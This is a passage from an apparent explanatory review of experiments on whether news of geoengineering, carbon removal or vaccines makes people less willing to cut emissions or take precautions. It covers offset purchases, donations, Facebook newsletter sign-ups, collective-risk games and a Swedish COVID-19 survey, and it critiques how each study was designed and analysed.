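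Respondents also said whether the United States should invest mainly in cutting emissions, mainly in geoengineering, in both or in neither. Republicans' answers hardly changed, and "neither" remained their most common choice. Among Democrats, the share choosing geoengineering alone was 7 percent after the substitute message and 5 percent after the complement message. The moral hazard message increased the share who wanted only emissions cuts from 25 to 27 percent and reduced the share who wanted both from 65 to 62 percent.

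The substitute message resembled Raimi and colleagues' major-solution article, yet it had almost no effect on what people wanted to do about emissions. The question may have been too coarse to detect a change, since a Democrat who went from wanting a high carbon tax to wanting a low one could still answer "both". Repetition is a less likely reason, because Magistro and colleagues found the same general pattern when they looked only at the first description each person saw. The experiment also had no group that was given only a definition of geoengineering, so it can compare the messages with one another but can't show whether all of them raised or lowered support for emissions cuts.

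A party label is also only one thing that might affect whether people trust a promise. The researchers presented as messengers in Magistro and colleagues' study worked for think tanks with known political leanings, so the small difference between researchers and podcasters doesn't mean people would treat a climate scientist and an oil company alike. Scott-Buechler's survey suggests they wouldn't, since Americans supported a carbon removal law less when a fossil fuel company endorsed it. Trust in AI companies might similarly affect how people respond to promises about alignment.

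Merk and Wagner found that Facebook messages about geoengineering had little effect on engagement unless the messengers and framings were extreme. Wagner says in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that producing moral hazard or its opposite requires dialling things up "to 1,000".

No experiment seems to have measured support for emissions cuts after attributing the same promise about solar geoengineering to a scientist for some participants and to an oil company for others. Such an experiment would need at least three groups: one that hears the promise from the scientist, one that hears it from the company, and a salience control that hears no promise.

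## Experiments that measure donations, purchases and sign-ups

People can say in a survey that they support a carbon tax without having to pay it, so researchers have also recorded what people do after they read about a technological fix. Germans could buy carbon offsets, Americans could give money to a climate charity, and Facebook users could join an environmental group's mailing list. Reading about solar geoengineering did not detectably reduce offset purchases or donations. But among liberals, mailing-list sign-ups were 36 to 57 percent lower after ads about geoengineering or carbon removal than after an ordinary ad about cutting emissions. The ads about technology may have weakened support for environmental action, or the ordinary ad may have been better at attracting sign-ups.

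### Why actions may differ from answers

People tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 results from 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Murphy, Allen and colleagues had earlier found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of only 1.35 across 83 results, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*.

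An experiment can still measure the percentage change in what people would pay if everyone exaggerates to the same degree. Suppose people who haven't read about a fix would pay €4 for offsets but say €8, and people who have read about it would pay €3 but say €6. Both the real and the stated amounts are a quarter lower among those who read about the fix. But the stated amounts can mislead if the text changes how much people exaggerate. Someone who has just read about a drastic technology may feel that a responsible person ought to favour emissions cuts, and say they do, without being willing to pay any more for them.

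A message can also change opinions without changing behaviour. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6 percent, and stirring up negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12.1 percent. But none of the 11 methods made people do more of an effortful task that led to tree planting, and several made them do less. The methods didn't involve promised fixes, but the results suggest that effortful behaviour is hard to increase and that even a well-meant message can reduce it.

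Measures of behaviour are also limited because they mostly capture small private acts. A person who buys fewer offsets may still vote for a carbon tax. Players in laboratory games, such as the one Cherry, Kroll and colleagues designed, also stake real money, but the climate in these games is imaginary.

### Carbon offsets in Germany

In spring 2015, Merk and colleagues recruited Germans through an online panel and gave each of them €10 to keep or spend on offsets. Everyone read about the causes and signs of climate change, then about two responses to it: cutting emissions, for example through wind power or less flying, and adapting, for example by building higher dikes. The final sample had three randomly assigned groups:

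- 243 people read nothing more.
- 204 people also read a forecast of heat waves, droughts and rising seas.
- 211 people also read about stratospheric particles.

The forecast was there to check that people didn't buy more offsets just because they had spent longer reading about the climate. The particle text, which Merk and colleagues print in their working paper, was balanced. People read that particles could slow warming much faster than emissions cuts, but also that the layer would need constant renewal, would not stop the oceans from acidifying, and might damage the ozone layer and people's health.

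This is a good design because both groups read a description of emissions cuts, which reminded them what prevention involves, and only one group also read the particle text.

Each offset cost €1 and cancelled 50 kg of carbon dioxide, roughly what a car emits driving from Hamburg to Berlin. Someone who spent the whole €10 would offset a little over 4 percent of the average German's annual emissions. The researchers paid 15 cents towards each offset so that people who already planned to buy some would do so during the experiment.

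| What people read | Offsets bought, on average | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change and the two responses | 4.00 | 3.51 to 4.49 |
| The same, plus the forecast | 4.22 | 3.70 to 4.74 |
| The same, plus stratospheric particles | 4.59 | 4.06 to 5.13 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The particle group bought 0.59 more offsets than the first group, and the published ranges imply a 95 percent range of about −0.1 to +1.3 for that difference, so a fall of more than about 15 cents per person looks unlikely. But the comparison with the forecast group does not rule out a fall of nearly 40 cents.

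The claim that people bought *more* depends on an adjusted analysis, which raised the difference to 0.77 offsets (p = 0.011). Critics have pointed out that the researchers adjusted for answers people gave after reading the text. This problem looks more serious here than in the American carbon-tax vote, where adjustment barely changed the estimate. Participants gave some of the answers after the purchase, including whether the research institute's handling of it had influenced how many offsets they bought. A person who bought none has a reason to blame the procedure, so this answer may partly result from the purchase decision it is supposed to explain.

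The larger estimate may also have an innocent explanation. The researchers used a Tobit model, which allows for the possibility that people who bought all ten offsets would have bought more if they could. But if the adjustment had improved the precision and left the difference at 0.59, the p-value would have been about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished: 375 for taking less than 12 minutes, 210 for answering "don't know" to an important question, and 19 for giving identical answers to whole blocks of questions. Dropping people who hadn't read the text makes sense, but the groups had different amounts to read, so a single time limit may have removed different kinds of people from each.

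The results broken down by how well people thought the particles would work give further reason for caution. The estimated effect on purchases was −0.1 offsets among people who thought the particles would not work at all, +1.1 among those who thought them largely ineffective, −0.2 among those who thought them effective, and +1.6 among those who didn't know. Merk and colleagues suggest that people buy offsets to avert a technology only if they think someone might use it. That could explain why the estimate was near zero among people who thought the particles would not work at all, but not why it was also near zero among those who thought them effective. With an average of about 50 readers per category, the differences between categories are probably noise.

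The claim in the paper's title, that knowledge of the particles does not reduce individual efforts, is better supported than its claim of an increase. But offsets are an imperfect measure of how much prevention people want. In an experiment with 255,000 customers of a delivery service, Rodemeier (2023, *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*) found that people bought more offsets when the price fell, but not when each offset cancelled more carbon. Some of Merk and colleagues' participants may likewise have been paying for the feeling of having helped.

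### Donations and petitions with the purpose hidden

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the purpose of their American experiment by including abortion and gene editing as topics alongside climate change. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering quiz questions, and could keep the money or give it to one of three charities, which worked on climate change, global poverty and the long-term future. They also saw links to three real petitions, one about the climate. The researchers recorded clicks on the links rather than signatures, to protect participants' anonymity.

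| Outcome | Racism text (696 people) | Emissions-cuts text (678) | Geoengineering text (910) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average climate donation, in pence | 3.16 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Clicked the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

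None of the five outcomes differed significantly between the geoengineering and racism groups. All five passed the equivalence test with the widest bound, 0.075 (about 0.15 SD).

That bound is loose, particularly for the donations, where it corresponds to a change of about 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. Only about 15 percent gave, so the text could have deterred a third of donors and the effect would still have counted as negligible. The 95 percent range is narrower, running from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 3.9, which makes it unlikely that the text deterred more than a fifth of donors.

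The carbon-tax result is the weakest of the five null results. Support for the tax was 0.084 points lower after adjustment (p = 0.083), with a range of roughly −0.18 to +0.01, or −0.13 to +0.01 SD. The results for the share of donors, petition clicks and intentions all passed a stricter equivalence test with a bound of 0.05, but the carbon-tax result failed it. The data are therefore quite compatible with a small fall in support for the tax. The four-group American experiment makes such a fall less likely, because its estimates for a wider set of policies were slightly positive.

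Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge that hiding the study's purpose may have made the geoengineering text too subtle, since participants read it alongside two others. They also acknowledge that the long survey may have tired participants. Few people failed the quiz, which suggests that most took in the texts. The sums were tiny, but the researchers cite evidence that the amount at stake has little effect on donations unless it is very large. The sample was also unusually well educated and liberal (57 percent were liberal and 24 percent conservative).

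The researchers also suggest that better-designed studies are less likely to find moral hazard. They scored five earlier papers on whether each had a hidden purpose, a salience control and a measure of behaviour. They credited two papers with two of these features and the other three with fewer. The two higher-scoring papers found no moral hazard among ordinary participants, but five papers are too few to establish a pattern. The scoring is also debatable, because the German offset experiment seems to have had two of the features. It measured real purchases and had a salience control, a group that read only about climate change and conventional responses. People often cite that experiment as evidence of crowding in.

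### Newsletter sign-ups on Facebook

In three experiments, Merk and Wagner paid to show about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements from a large American environmental group, which they don't name. They counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Liking the page takes one click and is visible to friends, while signing up is private but requires giving an email address and receiving regular messages. Merk and Wagner consider signing up more demanding.

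The first experiment, in June 2018, compared pairs of short ads. In one pair, one ad asked whether "clean technology" could help address climate change, and the other asked the same about "solar geoengineering". Both invited people to promote sensible policy. Mentioning geoengineering made no significant difference to likes in this pair or in the two others with similar wording.

In the plain version of a fourth pair, the group accused "Big Oil" of making excuses, and in the other it called geoengineering Big Oil's latest excuse. Both versions carried a picture that the researchers call "madmen". Among liberals interested in the environment, 2.29 percent liked the page after the geoengineering version and 3.03 percent after the plain one. Among conservatives interested in the environment, 2.30 percent liked it after the geoengineering version and 1.70 percent after the plain one. Merk and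 Wagner attribute both gaps to the plain version, after which liberals liked the page unusually often and conservatives unusually rarely. They present this pair as the exception to their null result, but by a rough calculation from the published rates, neither gap is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The other two experiments, in 2019, used longer ads and reached only people who had shown an interest in the environment. There were three kinds of ad:

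- The *mitigation* ad described emissions as the root cause of climate change and asked people to support the group's work on reducing them.
- The *complement* ads described carbon removal or solar geoengineering as leaving the root cause untouched. They urged people not to be distracted and asked them to support the same work on reducing emissions.
- The *substitute* ads described either technology as limiting climate change without any need to cut emissions, and asked people to support the group's work on exploring it.

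| Ad | Sign-ups, liberals | Sign-ups, moderates | Sign-ups, conservatives | Likes, liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% | 2.70% |
| Carbon removal, complement | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% | 2.60% |
| Carbon removal, substitute | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% | 2.13% |
| Geoengineering, complement | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% | 3.07% |
| Geoengineering, substitute | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% | 2.74% |

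All four technology ads had lower sign-up rates than the mitigation ad among liberals, moderates and conservatives. For liberals, all four differences are significant at the 1 percent level. For moderates, the difference is clearest for the carbon removal ads. The differences among conservatives are not significant, but few conservatives signed up after any ad. If Facebook showed the five ads equally often, about 38 conservatives signed up after the mitigation ad and between 26 and 33 after each of the others. With numbers that small, a real drop of a quarter could easily fail to reach significance.

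These results don't fit well with the paper's title, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. Merk and Wagner write that engagement with climate action "is crowded out" in the newsletter campaign. They still report no effect overall, because likes in the first experiment hardly changed and likes in the third followed no clear pattern. Among moderates, for instance, the geoengineering complement ad raised likes from 2.55 to 3.56 percent. But the evidence for the fall in liberals' sign-ups is much stronger than that for the "madmen" exception.

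The word "balanced" in the title is also a doubtful description of these ads. None of them mentioned a risk of geoengineering or carbon removal. The substitute ads presented the technology as a replacement for prevention, and the complement ads contained a warning against it.

The differences amount to about one person in every hundred who saw an ad, so "little effect" could be defended on the basis of their size. Even the largest fall among liberals is only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is inside the bound that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo treated as negligible. But standard deviations are a poor guide to rare behaviour, because the same fall means that the environmental group loses more than half of its new liberal subscribers.

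The comparison isn't quite a randomised experiment either. Facebook's software shows each ad to people who are likely to respond, so different ads may have reached different kinds of liberals. This may explain part of the fall for the carbon removal complement ad, which shrank from 36 percent to about 25 percent after Merk and Wagner adjusted for age, sex and the timing of the campaign. The fall for the geoengineering complement ad stayed at about 55 percent, so uneven delivery to people of different ages is unlikely to explain everything.

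### Crowding out or a better advertisement?

Even if the fall in sign-ups is real, it may not be crowding out. The substitute ads are the easiest to discount as evidence of crowding out, because they asked people to support something else. A liberal who declines to help an environmental group explore solar geoengineering may want emissions cuts as much as ever. Merk and Wagner had predicted that crowding out would make people respond more to the substitute ads, but people responded less.

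The complement ads give a fairer test because they contained the same request as the mitigation ad. Among liberals, the sign-up rate was 2.06 percent for the mitigation ad and 1.32 and 0.89 percent for the complement ads. But the complement ads were longer, had different pictures and opened by describing an unfamiliar technology, so many users may have scrolled past before they reached the request. In that case, the lower rates would show that explaining carbon removal is a poor way to recruit subscribers, but not whether people who understood the explanation felt less need to cut emissions.

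Two other results make reassurance an unlikely explanation. Liberals liked the group's page about as often after the same complement ads as after the mitigation ad, although people who had become complacent would presumably have liked it less. Liberals also signed up less after the geoengineering complement ad than after the substitute ad (p = 0.025), even though only the substitute ad described emissions cuts as unnecessary. Neither result is decisive, because liking a page takes very little effort and the two ads made different requests.

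Another ad could help test whether the promise of a technology reduced sign-ups. It would match the complement ads in length and request, but warn against a distraction that offers no fix, such as arguments about plastic straws. If sign-ups fell just as much, the promise would not be the cause. For now, the newsletter results are good evidence that the standard appeal works better, but weak evidence of crowding out.

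### Which baseline to use

The same problem arises in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's results. People's intention to cut their own emissions averaged 3.25 after they read the geoengineering text, 3.29 after the racism text and 3.45 after the emissions-cuts text. The main analysis compares both climate texts with the racism text, so it doesn't test the larger gap between the geoengineering and emissions-cuts texts.

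The researchers test this difference in an appendix. It is −0.063 in their standardised units, with a standard error of 0.022, which meets their 1 percent threshold. That is about 0.18 points on the five-point scale, or 0.13 SD. They had not preregistered the comparison, and they don't count the difference as moral hazard because people who read about geoengineering scored no lower than those who read about racism.

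Their reasoning is sound if the question is whether hearing about geoengineering leaves people less willing to act than before, but it doesn't show that the description of geoengineering had no effect. Both climate texts began with the same paragraph about climate change. That paragraph might have raised intentions, and the description of geoengineering might then have lowered them. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that read only the opening paragraph. The table shows what three invented scores for that group would imply.

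| Score after the opening paragraph alone | Effect of describing geoengineering | Effect of describing emissions cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 3.35 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 3.45 | −0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row would be evidence of crowding out, while the top row would show only that reading about ways to cut emissions encourages people to cut them. The top row seems closer to the truth. The German participants had all read about emissions cuts, and those who then read about particles didn't buy fewer offsets. In the four-group American experiment, everyone had read about global warming, and adding a description of geoengineering didn't reduce support for climate policy. However, neither study measured this particular intention.

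The other outcomes in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment don't point clearly in either direction. Support for the carbon tax was also about 0.1 points lower after the geoengineering text than after the emissions-cuts text. By a rough calculation, the p-value for this gap is about 0.03, which misses their significance threshold. Slightly more people gave to the climate charity after the geoengineering text, and slightly fewer clicked on the petition. If describing geoengineering instead of emissions cuts weakens support for climate action, the effect appears in people's stated intentions rather than their behavior.

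The right baseline depends on what news of a fix replaces or is added to. A newspaper article about geoengineering may well replace one about football, in which case the relevant comparison is with an unrelated text. An environmental group that can afford only one advertisement has to choose between describing carbon removal and describing emissions cuts, so the right baseline is the ad about emissions cuts. A minister who adds a paragraph on carbon removal to a speech about a carbon tax needs to know how people respond to the tax with and without that paragraph, which is closest to what the German experiment tested.

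To test whether a promised fix weakens support for prevention, researchers need the salience control that describes only the problem. They could address all these questions with five groups: one reading about an unrelated subject, one about the problem alone, one about the problem and prevention, one about the problem and the fix, and one about the problem, prevention and the fix. None of these three studies had all five groups.

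## Group games in which a fix is available

Unlike the Germans who bought carbon offsets in the experiment on stratospheric particles, a government deciding whether to cut emissions has to consider what others will do. Its cuts achieve little if other countries don't join in, and another country might use geoengineering. Researchers have studied this problem with games in which small groups of people stand to lose real money. In two of them, players mostly contributed more to prevention when a fix was available. In another, the fix made almost no difference to contributions, but the players who controlled it often withheld it, perhaps because they expected the others to contribute less.

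### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes the original version, which 180 German students played in groups of six. The students sat at separate computers and didn't know who else was in their group. Each had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. After every round they saw what the others had given.

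If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, there was a 90 percent chance that they would all lose it. Nobody got contributions back in either case.

A player's best choice depends as much on what she expects the others to give as on how great she thinks the danger is. Suppose the other five each give €20, an equal share of the target. If she gives €20 too, she keeps her remaining €20 for certain. If she gives nothing, the group misses the target and she has a 10 percent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average, so she should contribute. But if the other five give nothing, even her whole €40 can't reach the target, and she should give nothing either.

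Only about half of the groups reached the target, even with a 90 percent chance of disaster if they fell short, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017). To test whether a fix crowds out contributions, researchers offer some groups a second way to avoid the loss and compare their contributions with those of the other groups.

### A fix that one player can overdo

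Cherry and colleagues ran such a test online with 120 students from a university in North Carolina. The students played 15 periods in groups of three, which the researchers reshuffled after each period. In every period each player had 100 units of experimental money to keep or invest in prevention. Groups had no target to meet, and the more a group invested, the less each member lost. The group did best if everyone invested everything, but a purely selfish player would invest nothing.

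Starting in period 6, 57 of the students could also choose a level of geoengineering at no cost, after seeing how much their group had invested. The highest level anyone chose applied to all three players in the group. Players wanted different levels and lost money if they got too much or too little. Geoengineering could not prevent all the losses, and a group that had invested more needed less of it.

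| Average investment per player | Periods 1–5 | Periods 6–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Never had geoengineering (63 people) | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| Had geoengineering from period 6 (57 people) | 48.1 | 41.0 |

Players with geoengineering invested about 8 units more than those without it (p = 0.029), but less than they had invested before it became available. Contributions usually decline in games like this, often because generous players see others giving less, and geoengineering seems to have slowed that decline.

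Cherry and colleagues suggest that players invested in prevention to restrain one another. On average, groups used about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for them, and in about 80 percent of these cases the player who wanted the most was responsible. The other two could not veto her choice, but they could reduce the amount she would want by investing more in prevention beforehand. McEvoy and colleagues describe this "anti-driver incentive" in their model of climate agreements.

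This explanation fits the rules of the game but not all the results. The player who wants the most geoengineering gets the level she wants, so she has no reason to fear the others. Yet the researchers found higher investment across players with different preferences. Alternatively, the new stage may simply have made people think afresh about the game. Contributions often recover when a game of this kind restarts, and only one group of students had a new stage to learn. A comparison group given an irrelevant new choice in period 6 would have helped rule this out. The experiment also had only eight sessions. Players influenced one another within a session, so one or two unusually generous sessions could account for part of the difference.

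Players who fear too much geoengineering might prefer to pay the person responsible to use less. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, let players make such payments in another laboratory game. In theory the payments should have worked, but they reduced excessive geoengineering only slightly, especially when several players were involved. Investing in prevention may therefore be one of the few ways players can protect themselves.

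### A fix that may fail

In the three-player game, everyone knew exactly what geoengineering would do. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, tested a technology that could fail disastrously. In their experiment, 104 people played in person in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. In some rounds the four players started with equal shares, and in others two players started with more than the other two.

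Each token a player gave protected 1 percent of what every member had left, so 100 tokens protected everything. If four players with 50 tokens each gave 25, they would all keep their other 25. But a selfish player would give less. If the other three gave 10 each, she would do best by also giving 10, and the group would protect only 40 percent of what it had left. Each player would then keep 16 of their remaining 40 tokens.

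Of the 104 players, 48 played a version with a second stage. In that stage, any member of a group could deploy a technology for free, but only if the group had given fewer than 100 tokens. If the technology worked, everyone kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them. The players knew the chance of success before they contributed.

A player who cares only about her average winnings should deploy the technology if its chance of success exceeds the share the group has already protected. With 40 percent protected, she should use a technology that works half the time, but not one that works 30 percent of the time. If she expects somebody to deploy the technology, she should contribute nothing, because contributions no longer affect whether she keeps her tokens. The researchers' model therefore predicted that the technology would crowd out contributions only when it was good.

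| Technology | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who chose to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| Works 90% of the time | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |
| Works 50% of the time | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| Works 30% of the time | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| Works 10% of the time | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |

The three riskier technologies raised contributions significantly. The most reliable one lowered them by about 12 tokens, but the fall was not statistically significant.

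Cherry and colleagues think players feared "rogue actors" who would deploy a bad technology on everyone's behalf. Any one player could do this. When the technology had a 10 percent chance of working, only about 7 percent of players chose to deploy it, but if the four members of a group decided independently, there was about a one in four chance that at least one of them would.

This makes the last few tokens much more valuable. Without the technology, members of a group that has given 95 tokens keep 95 percent of their remaining money. If there is a one in four chance that somebody deploys a technology that fails nine times out of ten, they keep about 74 percent on average. Five more tokens would reach the target and let them keep everything, a gain of 5 percentage points without the technology and about 26 with it.

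The 48 people who encountered all four technologies gave far less when the technology was reliable than when it was risky. This is the strongest evidence that the risk of failure mattered, because it compares the same people's choices. The comparison with no technology is weaker because it involves different people and only six sessions.

With the reliable technology, contributing less would not have been a mistake, even though the result looks like the beginning of crowding out. A player with 50 tokens would end up with 45 on average if nobody contributed and somebody deployed the technology, but with 25 if everybody contributed 25. By this measure, the groups that still gave 65 tokens were spending too much on prevention, though some players may have disliked even a 10 percent risk of losing everything.

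The increase in contributions also depends on a rule guaranteeing that nobody would deploy the technology if the group reached 100 tokens. No real emissions cut would guarantee that solar geoengineering was never used. In the earlier three-player game, prevention reduced the use of geoengineering but didn't rule it out.

Geoengineering was also free in both games, so it never competed with prevention for money. Andrews and colleagues report a game in which it did, although the players were protecting another group, not themselves. Each of four players could give 20 tokens directly or bet them for an even chance of giving 40. They tended to give directly when the target was 60 or 80 tokens, and were more likely to bet when it was 100 or 120, which they could not reach with direct contributions alone.

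### Citizens and policymakers

Andrews, Delton and Kline ran a game in which one person controlled the fix and other people paid for prevention. They first reported the experiment in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022) and describe it in more detail in their book.

Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth one cent each. A disaster would wipe out whatever they had left unless the group contributed 160 tokens. A fifth player, the "policymaker", had 60 tokens at risk but could not contribute. She decided whether to use geoengineering, which was free and would either prevent the disaster completely or have no effect. The computer showed her its chance of success, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. The citizens then learned whether she had used it, but not its chance of success or whether it had worked.

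The researchers chose a harmless and potentially complete fix because they thought this kind was most likely to cause crowding out. They also set the stakes so that citizens ought to keep contributing. If the other three gave 40 tokens each, a citizen who did the same would keep 60 for certain. If she gave nothing, she would keep 100 only if the fix worked. Giving nothing would be the better bet only if she thought the fix had more than a 60 percent chance of working.

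Citizens contributed about the same amount whether or not the policymaker had used geoengineering. In a follow-up experiment, Andrews and colleagues told only half the citizens which chances of success were possible, so the rest could imagine that geoengineering was certain to work. They also added a control group that never heard of geoengineering. Citizens gave about 50 tokens in every condition, which was more than their share of the target. Those who had heard of geoengineering gave very slightly less than the control group, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter much.

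By contrast, 99 percent of the policymakers used geoengineering when it had a 90 percent chance of working, but only 39 percent did when the chance was 10 percent. Geoengineering was free and could do no harm, so refusing to use it made sense only if using it would lead the citizens to give less.

In this invented example, a policymaker thinks her citizens have an 80 percent chance of reaching the target if she doesn't use the fix. The table shows the chance of avoiding disaster if she does use it, depending on how she expects the citizens to react.

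| Chance that the fix works | Citizens keep contributing (80% chance of reaching the target) | Citizens contribute less (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 73% |
| 50% | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% |

A policymaker who expects citizens to keep contributing should always use the fix. If she expects them to contribute less, she should still use the more reliable fixes but hold back the one that works 10 percent of the time, because using it would lower the group's chance of success from 80 to 73 percent. The policymakers in the experiment followed this second pattern, and Andrews and colleagues conclude that they expected moral hazard, though citizens did not reduce their contributions.

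A policymaker could also have followed a simpler rule, such as "don't bother with something that probably won't work", and rejected the same technologies without considering the citizens. Or she might have brought her real-world worries about geoengineering into a game where it was harmless. Researchers could test these explanations by keeping the policymaker's decision secret from the citizens. If policymakers still withheld the unreliable fix, distrust of the citizens could not be the reason.

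In another version by Andrews and colleagues, geoengineering could backfire, so the right choice was to withhold it when it was unreliable. Policymakers rarely used it when the odds of success were poor. Those who belonged to the group and stood to lose money with everyone else made nearly the same choices as those whose own money was safe. This is mildly reassuring about rogue actors, but a group in which four people can each deploy a bad technology is in more danger than one in which only one person can.

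### Expecting complacency in others

The British survey by Corner and Pidgeon also suggests that people find moral hazard plausible. Participants who read Professor North's warning about distraction from emissions cuts found it more convincing than others found his optimistic argument. The version they read accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in their ratings.

This doesn't quite show that people believe the warning's prediction. The optimistic argument also implied that people would do less to cut emissions, but presented this as good news, so someone may have preferred the warning only because they thought smaller emissions cuts would be bad. Corner and Pidgeon acknowledge that they could have used a different rebuttal, in which geoengineering would exist alongside emissions cuts without weakening them, much as flood defences and other ways of adapting to climate change do now.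 They didn't test how convincing people would find it.

They did, however, ask participants separately whether geoengineering would lead them, other people or politicians to do less about climate change. Members of environmental groups, and people who strongly valued other people's welfare and nature, were more likely to expect the public and politicians to do less, but not themselves. Climate sceptics were less likely to expect this of others but more likely to expect it of themselves. People of higher socio-economic status, and those who strongly valued wealth and power, were also more likely to expect it of themselves.

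People who valued wealth and power also agreed more that geoengineering made the risks of climate change seem worse than they had thought. They may have had both reactions, or they may have been more inclined to agree with statements in general. Only 28 percent of the sample had heard the word "geoengineering" before, and 2 percent said they knew a fair amount or more about it, which means many of these answers were guesses.

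Expecting others to be complacent could itself weaken prevention. In the original collective-risk game, a player who expects the others to give nothing has no reason to contribute, while one who expects them to fall slightly short has a good reason to give more. The citizens in the geoengineering game could have reacted either way, but their contributions hardly changed.

The more immediate danger is that people in authority will keep a useful fix from the public. Fear of moral hazard may have kept scientists from discussing geoengineering for years. The policymakers in the game similarly withheld their fix, with less excuse because it had no side effects. Withholding it probably did little harm when it had only a 10 percent chance of working, since citizens were giving more than enough on average to reach the target anyway.

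### What the rules leave out

Games are good for studying how people respond to incentives, because researchers choose the incentives and can change one at a time. Andrews and colleagues note that even players who deny climate change play like everyone else, since they accept the disaster in the game as given. For the same reason, the games can't show how news of a fix affects people's beliefs about the problem.

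In these games the researchers tell players how serious the danger is and usually how well the fix works. Players therefore can't infer that the disaster must be serious because scientists are considering drastic measures, or that it must be mild because they have found a remedy. If contributions rise when a fix is available, alarm about the climate is an unlikely cause. Players may instead contribute more because they fear what another player will do with the fix, which voters reading a newspaper may never think about.

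The games leave out trust for the same reason. Players have little reason to doubt a 90 percent chance of success when the computer makes the draw. Nobody can reliably give voters such a figure for stratospheric particles, and people who claim to may have an interest in promoting the technology. The games also have no oil company that profits from delay, and no party loyalties that lead people to accept a claim from one politician and reject it from another. Andrews and colleagues also mention scholars who think climate policy depends less on whether countries cooperate than on whether the people who gain from it have more power than those who lose. A game in which everyone wants to avoid the same disaster leaves out most of that conflict.

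It is less clear how much the choice of players matters. They were students or people recruited online rather than ministers, and they risked around $20 or less. Andrews and colleagues cite a study in which 102 experienced negotiators, including former members of Congress, played a bargaining game much as ordinary people did, though with more strategic skill. This is some reason to think a minister would understand the threat of another country's geoengineering at least as well as a student does. But ministers also have to win elections, which none of these games included.

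## Vaccines, remedies and scientific progress

The clearest case of crowding out comes from Sweden in December 2020, where people who had just read that effective COVID-19 vaccines were on the way planned to take fewer precautions than people who hadn't. This is strange, because a vaccine that will arrive soon makes it more worthwhile to avoid infection in the meantime. Other researchers have found that people relax after reading about remedies for debt and smoking, or about scientific progress in general, but those findings are narrower or less reliable.

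### Swedes in December 2020

*Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance* (Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,617 people conducted between 10 and 13 December 2020, as Britain was giving its first vaccinations. The sample matched the Swedish population in age, gender and region. Sweden had few compulsory restrictions, so people largely decided for themselves how careful to be.

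All participants read that some vaccines were more than 90 percent effective, that vaccination had begun in some countries, and that the EU would probably approve a first vaccine by the end of the month. A randomly chosen half read this before answering questions about their plans, and the rest read it afterwards.

People who read the news first scored 0.19 SD lower on ten intended precautions, such as keeping two metres from others, avoiding trips within Sweden and isolating themselves if they developed a cough. The 95 percent range is about −0.26 to −0.12 SD, and adjusting for characteristics such as age and income barely changed the estimate. The effect is small, but results from the four-group American experiment on solar geoengineering suggest that a fall even a third as large was unlikely there.

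The same people were also less willing to join a voluntary programme in which the government would ask them to stay at home. Across nine versions described to them, with different lengths, rules and payments, willingness to join was about 4 percentage points lower (0.12 SD). This estimate is less certain, with a range from about −0.22 to −0.02 SD.

The team had called its 2020 working paper *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Social Distancing*. The later title is more accurate, since the experiment measured only what people said they would do. In earlier research, answers to such questions correlated with real behaviour, such as buying a mask, but a text can still change people's answers without changing what they do.

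### Why the news should have made people more careful

Suppose that a careless person has a 50 percent chance of catching the virus this winter and a careful person has a 10 percent chance. Anyone who escapes this winter has an 80 percent chance of catching it later, unless a fully effective vaccine arrives in spring. With these invented numbers, the chance of ever catching the virus is:

| | Careless this winter | Careful this winter | Reduction from being careful |
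|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Vaccine in spring | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

A vaccine makes being careful over the winter five times as valuable, because caution can then prevent infection altogether instead of mostly delaying it.

The earlier model, in which a better fix always lowers the benefit of prevention, assumes that the fix can repair harm that people failed to prevent. Solar geoengineering fits that assumption fairly well, because particles released in 2060 would offset some of the warming from carbon dioxide emitted today. The model doesn't apply to vaccines, because a vaccine that arrives in spring can't undo an infection caught at Christmas.

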